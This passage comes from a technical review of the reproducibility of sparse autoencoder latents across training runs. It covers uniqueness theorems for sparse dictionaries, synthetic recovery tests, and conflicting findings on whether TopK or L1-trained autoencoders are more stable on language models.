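although no latent has become more stable. Training can do the removing. On Pythia-70M, the weight penalty in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* raised the share of live latents that meet the strict rule from under 2% to about 35%. At $k = 40$, it also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. In absolute terms, that is a rise from fewer than 330 shared latents to about 600. The improvement is real, but it is closer to a doubling than to the more than tenfold rise in the percentage, and the 600 make up less than 4% of the original dictionary.

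The paper itself suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. It proposes a comparison with ordinary SAEs of about 1,500 latents but doesn't run it. There is reason to expect those smaller SAEs to do well, because in Paulo and Belrose's experiments the overlap between seeds rose as the width fell. A smaller dictionary may be the better choice, but a higher percentage of shared latents isn't enough to show that without the number of shared latents and some measure of what the missing ones did.

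### Diagnosing a surprising score

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score starts near 1 and falls during training | The runs share starting weights | Match the untrained dictionaries, and count matched latents at the same position |
| The mean is between 0.1 and 0.5 and few pairs are close | Chance agreement, or columns that lean towards the same few dimensions | Match random directions with the covariance of the activations |
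| SAEs on a randomised model score as high as those on the trained one | The latents reflect the text or the architecture | Look at how many different tokens each shared latent fires on |
| Many pairs sit around 0.5 to 0.7 | The runs use rotated axes within shared subspaces | Compare the subspaces that small groups of latents span |
| The nearest-neighbour score is much higher in one direction | One run has split latents that the other keeps whole | List the latents that share a nearest neighbour |
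| Nearest-neighbour scores in both directions are well above PW-MCC | The runs have duplicated different features | Find each latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary |
| The histogram has a peak at the chance level | Dead latents, or live ones with no counterpart | Recompute over live latents and report how many there are |
| The signed score is far below the absolute one | The matching has paired opposite directions | Count negative cosines among the matched pairs |
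| Dictionaries of different widths score close to 1 | The larger one contains the smaller one | Divide by the larger width as well |
| The mean and the shared fraction rank two methods differently | The similarities have different distributions | Plot the histograms and use several thresholds |
| The shared percentage rises as live latents disappear | Training has removed unstable latents | Compare counts, and train an ordinary SAE of the smaller width |

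## Whether agreement between runs shows that true features were found

Two runs can agree because both found the features the language model uses or because both made the same mistake. Researchers can't check which happened on a real model, because they have no list of its true features. They rely instead on theorems about sparse codes, which give conditions under which only one dictionary can explain the data. They also run synthetic experiments, where they define the true features themselves and compare them with what an SAE learns.

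### When a sparse description is unique

Let $A$ be a dictionary with $d$ columns in $m$ dimensions, where $d$ is larger than $m$. Of the many weighted sums of columns that give a particular vector, there may be only one that uses at most $k$ columns. $A$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries,

$$Af = Af' \implies f = f'.$$

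For $k = 1$, the condition fails if two columns are parallel. For $k = 2$, it also fails if, for example, $a_1 + a_2 = a_3 + a_4$, because the same vector can then be written as two different two-term sums. In general, the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent.

This is a mild requirement. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every matrix satisfies it once $m$ is at least $2k$. But checking whether a particular matrix satisfies it is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently for large matrices.

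The spark condition makes codes unique when the dictionary is known. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that under the same condition the data can also determine an unknown dictionary, which is a harder problem. Suppose the data are vectors $Af_i$, where the codes $f_i$ are $k$-sparse and cover enough different combinations of columns. Then any dictionary $B$ with $d$ columns that reproduces all the data exactly from $k$-sparse codes is the same as $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns.

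The proof is easiest to see with three columns in three dimensions and $k = 2$. Every data vector lies in one of three planes, each containing two columns of $A$. $B$ also has only three pairs of columns, so if there are enough data vectors in one of $A$'s planes, at least two must use the same pair from $B$. That pair then spans the same plane, so $A$ and $B$ have the same three planes. Any two of these planes meet in a line, and the column they share lies along it, so the columns of $B$ point along the same lines as those of $A$.

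Song and colleagues apply this result to two TopK SAEs trained on the same data. If both reconstruct the data perfectly, both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, and the data contain the required codes, the two dictionaries must match. (Hillar and Sommer's original theorem needs the spark condition for only one of the two.) To conclude that the shared dictionary is the true one, one must also assume that the activations are $k$-sparse sums of the columns of some true dictionary, and that this dictionary has the right size and satisfies the spark condition. Song and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the true dictionary requires extra assumptions of this kind.

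### The round-trip proof

Song and colleagues show that a trained SAE satisfies the spark condition if its encoder $E$ recovers every $k$-sparse code $f$ from the decoded vector $Af$, meaning $E(Af) = f$.

The proof is by contradiction. If the condition failed, there would be a non-zero vector $h$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $Ah = 0$. We can divide those entries into two groups of at most $k$, then put the first group in $f$ and the second, with its signs reversed, in $f'$, so that $h = f - f'$. Then $Af = Af'$, so the encoder receives the same input for $f$ and $f'$ and gives the same output, which cannot equal both.

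The proof is correct, but no ordinary SAE with more latents than dimensions can exactly meet its premise when $k$ is 2 or more. An SAE's encoder computes each activation as a dot product plus a bias before it selects the top $k$. When latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, the encoder must return the right value of $f_i$ whatever the value of $f_j$. Its row for $i$ must therefore be perpendicular to column $j$ of $A$ and have a dot product of 1 with column $i$. Since this applies to every pair, $W_{enc}A$ must be the $d \times d$ identity, which has rank $d$. But $W_{enc}A$ passes through only $m$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $m$, which is less than $d$.

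Fortunately, an approximate round trip is enough. Song and colleagues allow for one without working out how approximate it can be, but the same argument gives a limit. Suppose that $E(Af)$ always differs from $f$ by at most a fraction $\delta$ of the length of $f$. Since $f$ and $f'$ have no active latents in common,

$$\|h\| = \|f - f'\| \le \delta\,(\|f\| + \|f'\|) \le \sqrt{2}\,\delta\,\|h\|,$$

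which is impossible if $\delta$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. So even an encoder with errors of 70% would do. The difficulty is that the limit applies to every $k$-sparse code, including those that combine the most similar latents, whereas a measurement on sampled codes mostly shows what happens in typical cases.

A 2025 preprint of *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues) claimed that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's prerequisites. The 2026 version omits this claim and treats a high PW-MCC on a language model as evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee.

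An SAE can also learn a good dictionary but a poor encoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore measures agreement between seeds separately for dictionaries and codes. It also replaces each SAE's encoder with a solver that computes sparse codes using the learned dictionary. If two runs' codes agree when computed by the solver but not when computed by their own encoders, the encoders are causing the disagreement.

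### How much data the guarantee takes

The number of codes that suffice depends on the guarantee one wants. Song and colleagues' main synthetic test has 16 true features with three active at a time, so there are $\binom{16}{3} = 560$ possible combinations of active features.

| Guarantee | Number of codes | With $d = 16$, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| One specially constructed set of codes works for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition | $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ | 940,800 |
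| Random codes, $k+1$ from each combination, work for a given dictionary with probability one | $(k+1)\binom{d}{k}$ | 2,240 |
| One specially constructed set of codes works even with a little noise | $d(k-1)\binom{d}{k} + d$ | 17,936 |

The first row is the version that Song and colleagues cite. It requires 940,800 codes, and their test had only 50,000 training samples, but fewer codes than the row requires may be enough. The second row, also from Hillar and Sommer, fits the experiment better because it concerns random codes. The 50,000 samples average about 89 per combination, so every combination almost certainly has the four it needs. The true dictionary is then almost certainly the only one of its size that reconstructs the data perfectly.

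The third row is from Garfinkle and Hillar, who allow for small reconstruction errors and show that the error in the recovered dictionary grows at most in proportion to those errors. The required total is smaller, at 17,936 codes, but it must include 1,121 codes for each of 16 chosen combinations. The 50,000 random samples do not meet this requirement because they give only about 89 codes per combination. Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations on small problems suggest that much less data usually works.

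Language models are far from meeting the conditions of any of the three guarantees. Song and colleagues' best TopK SAE on Pythia-160M uses 20 of its 16,384 latents at a time, which allows more than $10^{65}$ combinations, but it was trained on only 500 million tokens. Its reconstructions are also imperfect.

The number of latents also matters, because nobody knows how many true features a language model has. Garfinkle and Hillar extend their theorem to dictionaries with more latents than true features, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With 16 true features and $k = 3$, one extra latent reduces the number of features the guarantee covers from 16 to 14. With twice as many latents as features, it covers none unless $k = 1$.

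Finally, these theorems describe perfect solutions, and Hillar and Sommer leave open whether training will find one. That question matters most when comparing seeds, since runs differ mainly because they reach different imperfect solutions.

### Recovery in the matched test

Song and colleagues' main test uses conditions that favor the SAE. They drew 16 true features at random in eight dimensions, and each sample was a sum of three randomly chosen features with independent Gaussian coefficients. The SAEs had as many latents as there were true features, and the TopK SAE used the true $k$. (A separate test covers wrong values of $k$.) They trained each type of SAE with five seeds and compared the learned dictionaries with the true features using GT-MCC.

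The TopK SAE reached a GT-MCC of 0.97 and the Standard SAE 0.63. In both cases, PW-MCC rose and fell with GT-MCC during training and ended at a similar value. The Standard SAE's scores peaked at about 0.72 and then fell. This is useful evidence for PW-MCC, because someone without access to the true features could have used it to see that the dictionary was getting worse.

However, chance scores are high in eight dimensions. The formula for random directions gives a typical cosine of about 0.68 for the nearest of 16. One-to-one matching lowers this somewhat, but a GT-MCC of 0.63 may still be no better than chance. The Standard SAE may have recovered almost nothing, in which case its two scores agree because both are near chance. This doesn't affect the TopK result, which is far above chance.

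The test may also put the Standard SAE at a disadvantage. Gaussian coefficients are negative half of the time, but ReLU activations never are, so a ReLU SAE needs two latents for each true feature, one for each direction. The Standard SAE has only 16 latents for 16 features, half of what it needs. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof allows negative activations, but their general description of TopK SAEs includes a ReLU. If the TopK SAE in this test could use negative activations, part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 comes from that ability rather than from how the two types enforce sparsity.

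Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They again gave the SAEs the correct width and sparsity. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. The uniqueness theorems, which require near-perfect reconstruction, don't rule out the failures, because these SAEs left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained.

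### More latents than features

Song and colleagues next gave the SAE too much capacity, with 160 latents for 80 true features and $k = 8$. GT-MCC was 0.95, but PW-MCC was 0.77.

They attribute the gap to selection ambiguity, in which several latents fit the same true feature about equally well, so different runs settle on different ones. As evidence, they rank one run's latents by similarity to the ground truth and find that the similarity stays high well past the 80th latent. The SAE has learned many near-duplicates, and small differences between runs determine which of them get matched.

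The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because GT-MCC covers only the 80 latents matched to true features, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. If those 80 latents match across runs at $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, as expected with independent errors, the remaining 80 pairs need to average only 0.64 to give a PW-MCC of 0.77. So the gap is compatible with every true feature having a stable latent in both runs and all the disagreement being among the other 80 latents.

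Song and colleagues test this more directly with an intersection ratio. They take two groups of 80 latents from one run, those that match the true features and those that match best with another run, and compute the share that the groups have in common. Picking both groups at random would give 0.5. The ratio rose during training but stayed below 1, so some latents that matched true features well were not among the most reproducible. A simpler check would be to compute PW-MCC only over latents that match a true feature.

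### Fewer latents than features

With 80 latents for 800 true features, GT-MCC was 0.75 and PW-MCC was 0.60. GT-MCC averages over the 80 latents, not the 800 features, so even a perfect score would mean that the SAE had found only a tenth of the features.

A related experiment used the same sizes in 20 dimensions, with three seeds. It divided the true features into equally common clusters and drew the active features for each sample from a single cluster:

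| Number of clusters | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

For random directions, the typical best cosine is about 0.67 among 800 true features and about 0.56 among 80 latents. These figures come from the chance formula, and Song and colleagues do not report a baseline. With a single cluster, the GT-MCC of 0.74 is therefore only about a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. Most of that 0.74 is due to 800 directions being crowded into 20 dimensions.

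The table also shows that agreement between runs can rise without better recovery of the true features. Increasing the number of clusters from one to 100 raises PW-MCC by 0.044 but leaves GT-MCC unchanged.

### Common and rare features

Some concepts are much more common in text than others. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into 10 clusters of 80 and made the cluster of rank $i$ appear with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ (a Zipf distribution). They trained SAEs with 80 latents and counted how many matched features in each cluster. The count for cluster $i$ was roughly proportional to $p_i^{\beta}$, where $p_i$ is the cluster's probability and $\beta$ was between 1.26 and 1.46, depending on $\alpha$.

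Because $\beta$ is above 1, common clusters get a larger share of the latents than of the samples. With $\alpha = 1$, the most common cluster accounts for 34% of the samples but gets about 36 of the 80 latents, or 45%. The rarest accounts for 3.4% of the samples and gets one or two latents. GT-MCC was also higher for the more common clusters.

From this, Song and colleagues propose an explanation of why stability depends on frequency. They divide the number of latents a cluster gets by the number of features in it. A ratio above 1 causes selection ambiguity, a ratio near 1 allows good recovery, and a ratio below 1 leaves some features without a latent. All three situations can occur in one SAE, so its common features can be stable while its rare ones are not. The ten-cluster experiment cannot test the whole explanation because it has 80 latents in total and 80 features per cluster, so no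 ratio can exceed 1.

A larger experiment had 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters of eight, with frequency dropping steeply among the rarest clusters. Frequency and agreement between runs were only weakly related with 80 or 160 latents. The relationship was clear with 1,000 latents, and with 10,000 it held over a wide range of frequencies.

This experiment supports the link between frequency and agreement, but it can't show that the stable latents are true features. Each cluster has eight features and each sample activates eight, so the features in a cluster always fire together. Samples from one cluster then fill an eight-dimensional subspace, and any eight directions that span it can reproduce them equally well, so neither reconstruction nor sparsity distinguishes the true eight features from the alternatives.

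The experiment also mixes instability caused by too few latents with instability caused by too little data. Beyond about rank 10,000, a cluster is expected to appear less than once in the 100,000 training samples, so an SAE would fail to learn such features however many latents it had.

### From agreement back to truth

Suppose that matched latents from two runs each have a cosine of $g$ with the same true feature. Each latent is then a mixture of the feature and an error perpendicular to it. If $c$ is the cosine between the two errors, the similarity of the latents is

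$$s = g^2 + (1 - g^2)\,c.$$

Agreement is lowest, at $2g^2 - 1$, when the errors are opposite ($c = -1$). When the errors are independent and there are many dimensions, $c$ is close to 0 and the agreement is about $g^2$. When the errors are identical, $c = 1$ and the latents agree perfectly, however far they are from the true feature.

| Cosine with the true feature, $g$ | Lowest possible $s$ | $s$ with independent errors | $s$ exceeds $g$ if $c$ is above |
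|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on recovery because it tracked GT-MCC in their synthetic experiments and did not overstate it. Under the formula, agreement is a lower bound when errors are independent, because it equals $g^2$, which is never more than $g$. But agreement overstates recovery when $c$ exceeds $g/(1+g)$, which is always less than one half, so the errors need only be moderately similar.

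Two runs will probably make similar errors because they have the same data, architecture and loss. Suppose that two perpendicular features $u$ and $v$ always fire together with equal strength. A single latent in the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs both and leaves room for another active latent, so training favours it in every run. If both runs learn it, they will agree perfectly on a latent whose cosine with each true feature is only 0.71.

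In most of Song and colleagues' experiments, features are active in random combinations, so an SAE gains little by merging particular pairs. Concepts in real text occur together in systematic ways, which makes runs more likely to share errors. The experiments therefore test the lower bound under favourable conditions.

PW-MCC is also lower than GT-MCC in these experiments partly because of how the scores are calculated. With excess capacity, GT-MCC leaves out half of the latents. With too little capacity, GT-MCC uses each latent's best match among 800 true features, while PW-MCC uses its best match among only 80 latents in the other run, so GT-MCC has the higher chance level. In both cases, one would expect PW-MCC to be lower even if it carried no information about recovery.

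Disagreement between runs is a safer basis for inference than agreement. If two latents have similarity $s$, they can't both have a cosine above $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$ with the same true feature. For a matched pair with a similarity of 0.2, that limit is 0.77, so at least one of the two is a poor version of any feature they might both represent. This inference is more reliable for individual pairs than for the whole dictionary. With excess capacity, two runs with a GT-MCC of 0.95 had a PW-MCC of only 0.77, below the 0.81 in the table, because spare latents count toward PW-MCC but not GT-MCC.

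An SAE can still have learned something real when its features match poorly across runs. In a synthetic experiment from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, SAEs recovered the subspace spanned by some true features even though no single latent aligned with any of them.

Agreement between runs is stronger evidence of true features when the runs have less in common. Two SAEs trained on separate samples of text cannot agree because of a quirk in one sample, and two SAEs with different sparsity rules are less likely to share a bias. Song and colleagues say they did not evaluate variation from changes in the training data.

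## Stability measured in language models, and why the studies disagree

Published estimates of the share of latents that two SAEs trained on the same language model have in common range from 30% to more than 80%. Much of this range comes from differences in width, training and the rule for counting a latent as shared. Studies also disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more or less stable than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which is harder to explain.

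### How many latents recur in TopK SAEs

In Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M's sixth MLP shared 42% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder vectors closely matched those of a latent in the other SAE. With seven more runs, about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs.

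If every latent had a 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would go unmatched in all eight, far less than the 35% observed. So a large group of latents must almost never recur. If 42% is typical of all pairs of runs, the remaining 65% of latents recur about 65% of the time ($0.42/0.65$). Paulo and Belrose also fitted curves to the decline in unmatched latents as runs are added. A power law that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unique to their run however many more runs were added.

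These percentages are less precise than they look. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in an earlier blog post that 53% of latents were shared in what appears to be the same set-up. Neither document explains the 11-point difference.

The lowest figure comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. A looser matching rule would raise such figures, but not close to full agreement. The EleutherAI post tested a rule with no similarity threshold, which required only that the encoder and decoder matchings give a latent the same partner. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, more than 30% of latents still failed to meet it.

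### Width, depth and model size

Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs overlap less, and several later results fit this. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched SAEs across seeds at three widths. The share of latents with a match fell from 92% at 512 latents to 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, which lowers overlap on its own. The number of matched latents still rose with width, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Wider SAEs therefore find more reproducible latents, but also many more that are not reproducible.

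At the other extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained SAEs with 15 latents to sort the reasoning steps of a 7-billion-parameter model into types. Across five seeds, 93% of latents matched at a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean was 0.886.

However, extra width doesn't always cost stability. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained TopK SAEs on three models at three widths and counted the unstable latents, meaning those that reappear in at most 5% of other runs:

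| Model and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Quadrupling the autoencoder's width more than halved the share of unstable features at layer 4 of both small models, but multiplied it by more than seven at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's main experiment used a single small model, so their finding that wider autoencoders are less stable may partly reflect the part of the network they studied.

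Stability also varies with depth, but the pattern differs between studies. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, stability generally rose with depth in GPT-2, but some Pythia settings did not follow this trend. Stability also depends on whether the activations come from an MLP or the residual stream, but the effect is inconsistent across models. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia.

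They also reported that smaller models tend to have more shared features. Their Llama SAEs were four times as wide as their main Pythia ones, though, and they used a different text corpus for each of their four models, so model size is only one of the things that changed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives a better comparison. It trained SAEs with five seeds per setting on eight models, with around 60 latents active at a time, and reports the percentage of the dictionary that recurs across seeds:

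| Model | TopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.5% | 75.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.3% | 77.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.8% | 83.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 80.5% |

Within the Pythia family, the two larger models have higher percentages than the smallest, and the two Gemma models are level. Llama has the highest TopK figure of the eight, but it had the lowest in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The 30% they found for Llama probably reflects their very wide SAEs and strict rule more than a general property of large language models.

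Undertraining explains some of the instability seen in short runs, but not all of it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 for 10 million to 10 billion tokens. As training lengthened, the share of unstable latents fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents, which reappear in at least 95% of other runs, was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly.

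### PW-MCC across seven architectures

On the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with half the width and a sixteenth of the text, Song and colleagues reached a far more optimistic result than Paulo and Belrose. The table gives each architecture's highest PW-MCC from the six sparsity settings they tried, on that model and on Gemma-2-2B:

| Architecture | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | Chosen setting | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B | Chosen setting |
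|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | $k = 20$ | 0.79 | $k = 80$ |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | $k = 20$ | 0.74 | $k = 80$ |
| Gated | 0.74 | penalty 0.06 | 0.70 | penalty 0.04 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | $k = 20$ | 0.58 | $k = 80$ |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | penalty 0.025 | 0.57 | penalty 0.025 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | target of 40 active | 0.74 | target of 40 active |
| Standard | 0.47 | penalty 0.06 | 0.57 | penalty 0.03 |

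P-Anneal is a variant that starts training with an L1 penalty and gradually changes the penalty so that it comes closer to counting active latents.

TopK leads on both models, and five of the seven architectures score slightly lower on Gemma than on Pythia. JumpReLU, however, rises from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, and Song and colleagues don't explain why. A ranking of architectures from one model may therefore not hold on another, even when the same group runs both experiments with nearly the same code and sweep.

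Song and colleagues say that, on Gemma, architectures which control the number of active latents directly are consistently more stable than those with an L1 penalty. Their table doesn't quite support this, because Gated SAEs use an L1 penalty but scored higher than Matryoshka SAEs on both models and higher than JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia. The number of dead latents fits the Pythia results better. TopK and Gated SAEs had fewer dead latents and scored 0.82 and 0.74, while Standard and JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.47 and 0.49.

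### Do matched latents get the same description?

A high cosine is only useful if the two latents represent something similar. To test this, Song and colleagues matched two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and collected the ten text passages that activated each latent most strongly. They asked GPT-4.1 to write an explanation of each latent from these passages, then asked the same model to rate how similar the two explanations in a pair were, from 1 to 10. They rated 20 pairs from each of five similarity bands:

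| Cosine similarity of the pair | Share of all pairs | Mean similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065–0.113 | 0.2% | 1.71 |
| 0.113–0.195 | 1.9% | 2.19 |
| 0.195–0.336 | 6.0% | 3.27 |
| 0.336–0.580 | 8.7% | 4.12 |
| 0.580–1.000 | 83.3% | 8.28 |

The score rises in every band, and it rises most in the top one. In a pair with low similarity, one latent might respond to mathematical symbols in LaTeX and the other to the structure of Go or Rust code. In a pair with high similarity, both might respond to the "births" tag in Wikipedia categories.

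The evidence is suggestive but limited. It covers 100 pairs from two runs, and the same model wrote and graded the explanations, so any stock phrases it tends to use could make two explanations look more alike. The top band is also too wide to help much in choosing a threshold. It runs from 0.58 to 1 and contains 83% of all pairs, so the table can't show whether explanations are as similar for a pair at 0.7 as for a pair at 0.95.

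The band sizes allow a rough comparison with Paulo and Belrose's percentage, because they imply that between 54% and 83% of pairs are above 0.7. The upper limit is 83% because the remaining pairs are below 0.58. For the lower limit, even if every pair in the other four bands had the highest similarity its band allows, the top band would have to average 0.89 for the overall mean to reach 0.82. Since no pair can exceed 1, at least 65% of the top band, or 54% of the whole dictionary, must be above 0.7.

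Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs therefore share between 54% and 83% of their latents by decoder similarity, compared with 42% for Paulo and Belrose's. Some of the gap must come from Paulo and Belrose's extra requirement on the encoder. The rest may come from their SAEs' larger width and different site. Training length can't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained 16 times longer, and longer training raises overlap.

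### Do frequent latents recur more often?

Song and colleagues also grouped the matched pairs of the TopK SAE by how often they fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Share of pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Estimated share of firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.8% | 0.514 | 0.280 | below 0.1% |
| 2.4–54.1 | 15.6% | 0.742 | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| 54.1–1,200 | 61.6% | 0.837 | 0.209 | 9.5% |
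| 1,200–26,700 | 21.8% | 0.888 | 0.157 | 74.9% |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.2% | 0.964 | 0.087 | 15.5% |

Similarity rises steadily with frequency, and the other architectures examined show the same general trend. The standard deviations show that frequency only weakly predicts the similarity of any one latent, since even the lowest-frequency bands contain close matches.

The last column uses the geometric midpoint of each band as the firing rate of every pair in it. The fourth band has 22% of the pairs but 75% of the firing, which is why weighting by firing rate raises the mean from 0.83 to about 0.89. The midpoints are rough, since they imply about 27 active latents per token when the SAE uses only 20, but arithmetic midpoints give the same weighted mean.

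*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also finds that stable latents generally fire more often than unstable ones. On GPT-2, stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable latents.

In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the latents that fire most often have counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fire least often have none. Between these extremes, the relationship partly reverses. Many latents without a counterpart fire more often than latents found in every run, and the firing rate seems to fall as similarity rises.

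Song and colleagues assign each pair the lower of its two firing rates, which may hide such a reversal. Suppose a latent fires 5,000 times per million tokens in one run and has no real counterpart in the other, so the matching pairs it with a leftover latent that fires 20 times per million. The pair then counts as rare, in the second band, even though the latent that failed to recur is frequent. Frequent latents that fail to recur therefore tend to disappear from the frequent bands, which would make the rise look steadier than it is. Paulo and Belrose use the firing rate from only one run, which avoids this problem. Each band in the table also covers more than a factor of 20 in firing rate, so a dip within a band would not show.

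Regrouping Song and colleagues' pairs by one run's firing rate would show how much of the disagreement comes from how the pairs were grouped. Some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in stability, because the two studies used activations from different parts of the network.

Selection ambiguity may make some frequent latents unstable, because common concepts get a disproportionate share of an SAE's latents. The EleutherAI post instead suggested feature splitting and absorption as explanations, but the later paper found no evidence of absorption.

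### TopK against L1

The two groups contradict each other most directly on the sparsity rule. Paulo and Belrose compared architectures on GPT-2 and found more overlap for Standard and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, than for TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found TopK the most stable and Standard the least stable on both models.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides a third result. It compared several types of SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

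| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
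| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

This supports Paulo and Belrose by a wide margin. At about 60 active latents, 81% of the L1 SAE's latents are stable, against 52% of the TopK SAE's. The L1 SAE also reconstructs less well, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because its stable share is still higher when the two SAEs explain almost the same share of the variance (76% with 91 active latents, against 62% for the TopK SAE with 32). Differences of a few points in this table are less reliable, because the same paper elsewhere gives 44.7% instead of 52.2% for what appears to be the same TopK setting.

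L1 is also more stable in most other measurements on language models. It leads by 14 to 29 percentage points in all eight models that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined. Chen and colleagues found L1 more consistent than TopK in all four of their comparisons, although these covered only small groups of selected latents. Song and colleagues' result has some support from CLIP, a vision model that relates images to text. On CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* found a mean matched cosine of 0.558 for TopK SAEs and 0.525 for ReLU SAEs at similar sparsity. That gap of 0.03 is about a tenth of the 0.34 gap between TopK and Standard in Song and colleagues' Pythia results.

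So the question is mostly why Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs did so badly. Other experiments already make several answers unlikely.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, L1 leads on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the two language models that Song and colleagues used.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found L1 more stable than TopK using the residual stream and 16,384 latents, the same site and width that Song and colleagues used on Pythia. Neither that site nor that width is therefore enough to make TopK more stable, though nobody has repeated exactly this comparison at Pythia's layer 8.

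Paulo and Belrose require encoders to match, while PW-MCC does not use encoders. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* does not use them either, but still finds the same ranking as Paulo and Belrose.

Training length seems unlikely to explain why L1 SAEs ranked last in Song and colleagues' study but first in the GPT-2 comparison. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. The GPT-2 comparison used one billion, but its larger batches meant it took half as many training steps. The long sweep over training tokens covered only TopK, so there is no direct test for L1.

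The choice of measure may partly explain the disagreement, since both comparisons that favour TopK average the cosines, while those that favour L1 count latents above a threshold. Song and colleagues' ranking could in principle reverse under a threshold of 0.7. The Standard SAE's mean cosine is 0.474, so at most $0.474/0.7$, or 68%, of its latents can be above the threshold, compared with at least 54% of the TopK SAE's. These ranges overlap, so the Standard SAE could have the larger share.

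But to reach 68%, the Standard SAE would need a very odd distribution, with every recurring latent matching at exactly 0.7 and every other latent at zero. If recurring latents matched at 0.9 and the rest at the chance level of 0.15, the share above the threshold would be 43%, below the minimum for TopK. So the measure is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Counting the pairs above 0.7 in Song and colleagues' SAEs would settle the question, but nobody has published that count.

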